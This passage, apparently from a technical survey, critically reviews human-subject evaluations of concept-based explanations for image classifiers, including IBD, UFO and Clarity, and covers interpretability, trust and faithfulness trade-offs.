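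A correlational explanation can also be good enough for prediction. As long as hedges and lawns occur together, someone who believes the network relies on hedges will predict its scores correctly. The predictions fail for a lawn without a hedge, or when someone tries to fix the network by reducing the weight of "hedge". In the example, subtracting the contribution of "hedge" would lower the score of a picture with only a lawn from 2 to 1.

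An explanation with no suspicious concepts justifies much less. DRSA could isolate the watermark because it doesn't depend on a vocabulary. A method limited to a vocabulary of objects and parts might leave the watermark in the residual or count it as part of "box", and the explanation of a carton would then look reasonable.

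## What people learn from a list of weighted concepts

Zhou and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how reasonable IBD's explanations looked. Each worker saw a photograph that "Robot A" and "Robot B" had both given the same scene label, with an explanation from each robot. The worker rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable, and could add a comment.

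Each explanation consisted of at most four heatmaps, simplified to masks over the brightest 20% of the picture. Masks from IBD and Network Dissection also had a concept name. Zhou and colleagues don't mention percentages or a residual when describing the interface, so the workers probably judged names and regions rather than a weighted sum. For the topiary garden, the four largest concepts make up only 40.88% of the score.

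### Judging which explanation is more reasonable

In the first experiment, both robots were the same network, and only the explanation method differed. Zhou and colleagues compared IBD with CAM, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers gave 200 evaluations. On average, the workers found IBD's explanations more reasonable than those from each of the other methods, for every network tested. The paper reports the size of this preference only in a bar chart.

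One worker preferred IBD's explanation of a locker room because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room", which is a judgement about locker rooms rather than about the network. The workers had the photograph, the label and their own knowledge of such places, but no way to tell how the network had reached its decision. A method that looked up the usual contents of a locker room, without using the network, might have done just as well.

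Ratings like these can favour an explanation that makes the network look better than it is. For the VGG16 that recognised cartons by a watermark, an accurate explanation would include the watermark, but "box" and "tape" would look more reasonable. The first experiment can support only the claim that IBD's explanations are more interpretable, though Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that the crowd evaluation also shows them to be more faithful.

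Workers disagreed about whether they preferred CAM's single heatmap or IBD's several. One chose CAM because it was simpler, and another chose IBD because it gave more detail. On average, workers preferred IBD, which surprised Zhou and colleagues because people are generally thought to favour simple explanations.

Later studies have often used ratings too. For *Concepts from Representations*, 39 volunteers saw an image, the prediction and the top concepts, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation had a causal relationship with the prediction. They could judge only whether such a relationship was plausible. The method filters concepts with a language model, which gives high scores only to those free of shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. The full method was rated higher than a version without this filter. But if a classifier relies on the background, the filter removes the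 words that would reveal it, which probably makes the explanation look better.

In *LLEXICORP* (2025), which describes a CNN's concepts in words, over 90% of responses agreed that the top-ranked concept was present and useful, with less agreement for lower-ranked concepts. The method also combines the concepts into a short summary, which 75% of participants found helpful for understanding the prediction.

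### Judging which network to trust

In Zhou and colleagues' second experiment, workers judged which of two robots was more trustworthy, a question with a right answer. The robots were different networks that used the same explanation method. One was always ResNet50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirrored ResNet50 with its filters flipped left to right. The workers saw one photograph, which both networks had classified identically, and had to judge from the two explanations.

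With IBD, people could tell that ResNet50 was more trustworthy than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, and they mostly rated the two versions of ResNet50 as equivalent. They did better with IBD than with CAM, but only about as well as with Grad-CAM, or marginally better. Grad-CAM gives no concept names, so the names seem to have added little.

The workers may also have been detecting a difference between the concept vectors rather than the networks. ResNet50 had the most accurate concept classifiers of the four networks, so its explanations should contain fewer wrong names even if all four relied on the same evidence. One worker preferred ResNet50's explanation of a kitchen scene because it correctly identified the "work surface", while most of the other network's names were "questionable". Accurate networks may usually have accurate concept vectors, and if so, people can use these explanations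 to choose between networks. But their choices wouldn't show that an explanation correctly describes the evidence either network uses.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a similar test with four other explanation methods, including Grad-CAM. Participants see explanations of five decisions on which three networks agree, then choose the network they think is most accurate. The researchers selected images for which the more accurate networks had more reasonable explanations. A correct choice therefore shows that someone can recognise a reasonable explanation, but not that reasonable explanations are a reliable sign of an accurate network.

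In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from concept scores. They showed 50 participants the concepts a model had used for an image, with each concept's contribution in green if it supported the classification and red if it opposed it. From this alone, participants judged whether the model had classified the image correctly. Each participant saw 30 images and rated each classification from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). A model's "trust" was its average rating.

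Trust rose with the share of listed concepts that were really in the picture (a correlation of 0.94 across models), but tended to be *lower* for more accurate models. Some of the models that Panousis and Marcos trained on CUB's bird photographs show how this can happen. The numbers of concepts below follow from the sparsity they report for a vocabulary of 312 attributes:

| Source of concept scores | Concepts used per image | Correct concepts | Accuracy |
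|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text vectors | 8 | 17.5% | 68.8% |
| CLIP's text vectors | 14 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| CLIP's text vectors | 51 | 15.3% | 83.2% |
| Detectors trained on labels | 11 | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Detectors trained on labels | 18 | 47.4% | 77.3% |
| Detectors trained on labels | 49 | 33.9% | 80.0% |

The model that classifies images most accurately also has the least accurate concepts. Someone who checks its explanation against the picture will find that most of the listed attributes are wrong, and may reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the classification is wrong too.

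Panousis and Marcos propose a measure called Clarity, the harmonic mean of the classifier's accuracy, the share of correct concepts and the share of the vocabulary left unused. Its correlation with trust was 0.97, slightly higher than that of the share of correct concepts alone. The regression they report implies that they compared only about eight models, too few to conclude much from that difference.

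### Predicting the network's answer

A person who understands how a network classifies images should be able to predict its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 participants in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They produced the weighted sums with a simple baseline instead of IBD. The baseline was a sparse logistic regression that predicts the network's output from concept labels. They wanted to test weighted sums as a form of explanation, whatever method produced them.

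Their instructions to participants include this explanation of "golf course":

$$2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71.$$

Each concept counts as 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. A photograph with only grass and sky scores $2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17$. One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" but 5.83 for "street", so the explanation predicts "street".

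In the test itself, participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface calculated the scores of four classes as they did so. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The classes had letters instead of names, so nobody could answer "bedroom" just by recognising a bedroom. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class:

| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
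|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is recall, the share of the concepts in a picture that participants ticked. Recall fell as the list grew, but the share of correct predictions barely changed. Perhaps the extra concepts in a long list have small weights, so missing one rarely changes the result.

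All four groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but weighted concepts had no clear advantage over examples. If the reported standard deviations (23.9 and 30.2 points) describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point gap between the 8-concept and example groups has a standard error of about 7.7. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues also calculated the prediction from the ticked concepts, taking the class with the highest score. The accuracy of these calculated predictions measures how well people recognise concepts, not how well they understand the network.

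The test was also easier than predicting the network in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the weighted sum, given the correct concept labels, picked the same class as the network, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly was guaranteed a correct prediction. The excluded photographs were the ones where what the concepts leave out had changed the network's answer.

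IBD's explanations would be harder to use for prediction, because no one can calculate $q \cdot a$ by looking at a photograph. Someone with IBD's list for "topiary garden" could check whether a new picture contains hedges, but would have to guess how much they add to the score.

At the end, participants saw how often explanations of each length matched the network, then chose how many concepts they would like in an explanation. 8 concepts were chosen by 28%, 16 by 33% and 32 by 21%, a total of 82%. Only 6% chose 64, the most accurate option. The recommended limit of 32 is based on these choices. The participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

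A stricter test takes the explanation away before asking people to predict the network's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes studies of this kind with 1,150 participants. In one, the network classified huskies and wolves, and the researchers had chosen the images to bias it, so ordinary knowledge of the animals was little help in predicting its answers. After seeing five examples with explanations, participants predicted its output for seven new images. They predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar design for explanations based on visual concepts, with a control group that sees no explanation.

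Other recent studies test single concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the ones they recognised in a word or two. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people find the image that didn't belong in a set representing one concept. These tests can show whether people understand a concept, but not whether they can use its weight. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people can predict a network's answers from IBD's weighted sums.

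### Understandability and faithfulness as objectives

One difficulty in comparing these studies is that researchers mean different things by a faithful or an understandable explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turn both properties into quantities that a program can optimise. In their method, one function turns the network's features into concept scores, and a second turns those scores into class scores. Both are linear in the experiments. Training minimises

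$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{mimic}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}.$$

$L_{\text{mimic}}$ measures how far the explanation's output is from the network's, and $L_{\text{align}}$ measures how far the concept scores are from the labels on the probe images. The two $\lambda$ coefficients set the relative importance of these losses.

UFO defines three levels of faithfulness. At the lowest, the explanation only has to predict the same class as the network on the probe images. At the next, it has to reproduce all the class scores on those images. At the highest, it has to reproduce them for every possible image, which UFO doesn't attempt because no dataset contains every image. For a linear last layer, however, an explanation reproduces a class score for every possible feature vector exactly when its weighted sum of concept vectors equals $w$. IBD's named concepts alone don't reach this level because their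 weighted sum differs from $w$ by the residual.

An explanation becomes more understandable in UFO if it uses simpler functions, fewer concepts or simpler concept values. Yes-or-no labels are the simplest values, followed by probabilities and then unrestricted numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied only the type of value, keeping the number of concepts at 16 or 32. For explanations trained to reproduce all the class scores of a ResNet18, the average distance from the network's output was:

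| Task | Yes-or-no labels | Unrestricted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 4.20 | 0.93 |
| 16 scene groups | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| 20 common scenes | 4.12 | 2.20 |

The results don't consistently support the researchers' conclusion that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful. On the indoor/outdoor task, probabilities gave a distance of 6.79, worse than the simpler labels. When explanations only had to predict the right class, unrestricted numbers did worst on that task (15.08, compared with 7.13 for labels). Unrestricted numbers can also carry information unrelated to the named concept, so a closer match to the network doesn't mean that the concepts explain more of it.

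UFO also helps explain why concept-based methods disagree. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each class under six combinations of objectives. Two explanations of the same class typically had only one of these concepts in common, or two concepts on the indoor/outdoor task. With yes-or-no labels, the leading concepts for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (with a negative weight) and "pillow" when the explanation had to reproduce all the scores. When it only had to predict the class, they were "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan".

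They argue that each objective favours a different kind of concept. Yes-or-no labels favour common objects, because the label for a rare object is nearly always "no" and so carries little information. Common objects also tend to be large and easy to learn. Learned scores vary from image to image even when the object is absent, so rare concepts can be useful too. But part of the disagreement existed before training. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts separately for each type of value, so the explanations drew on different vocabularies.

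They also compared their method with IBD on 20 scenes. All of IBD's lists have seven concepts, which supports the cap suggested by the topiary garden. Here are four concepts from each list for three of the scenes:

| Scene | IBD | UFO |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | stove, refrigerator, kitchen island, screen door | grandstand, coffee maker, backpack, faucet |
| bedroom | headboard, pillow, eiderdown, shower | grandstand, coffee maker, ladder, clock |
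| conference room | bulletin board, wineglass, trouser, escalator | grandstand, platform, microwave, desk |

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference to IBD allowing only positive coefficients. This probably isn't the only cause, since UFO also removes rare and correlated concepts and then fits the network's outputs instead of its weights. But the restriction does affect how reasonable a list looks. UFO can include "grandstand" in its list for a kitchen, presumably because a grandstand is evidence against a kitchen, while IBD must leave such evidence in the residual. Crowd workers would probably prefer IBD's list, even though it contains only the evidence in favour.

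### Short lists leave more out

Shorter lists of concepts are easier to read but can leave a larger residual, so IBD's mean residual of 65.9% is partly a result of keeping its lists readable. The trade-off that UFO measured doesn't concern length.

The bird models also lose accuracy when they use fewer concepts. Among those that use CLIP's text vectors, going from 51 concepts per image to 8 lowers accuracy from 83.2% to 68.8%. With trained detectors, going from 49 to 11 lowers it by only 2.5 percentage points, so the loss depends a great deal on the concept scores. These models also select concepts differently, which may account for some of the difference.

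A list can be short even when the vocabulary is large. In *Concepts from Representations*, accuracy keeps improving until the vocabulary has about 300 concepts, but each image's sum uses only a few of them. IBD likewise selects about seven of its 660 concepts for each class. But someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over others has to read several lists. Four classes with seven concepts each can involve 28 different names, which is close to the recommended limit of 32.

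Showing the residual next to a short list would at least let readers see how much is missing. Many participants in the 125-person study took such information into account when they had it, and some chose longer explanations because those matched the network more often. No one has tested whether a residual of 46% would make people suitably cautious about "topiary garden". Researchers could show two groups the same concepts, give only one group the residual, and compare how confidently each group predicts the network's answers.
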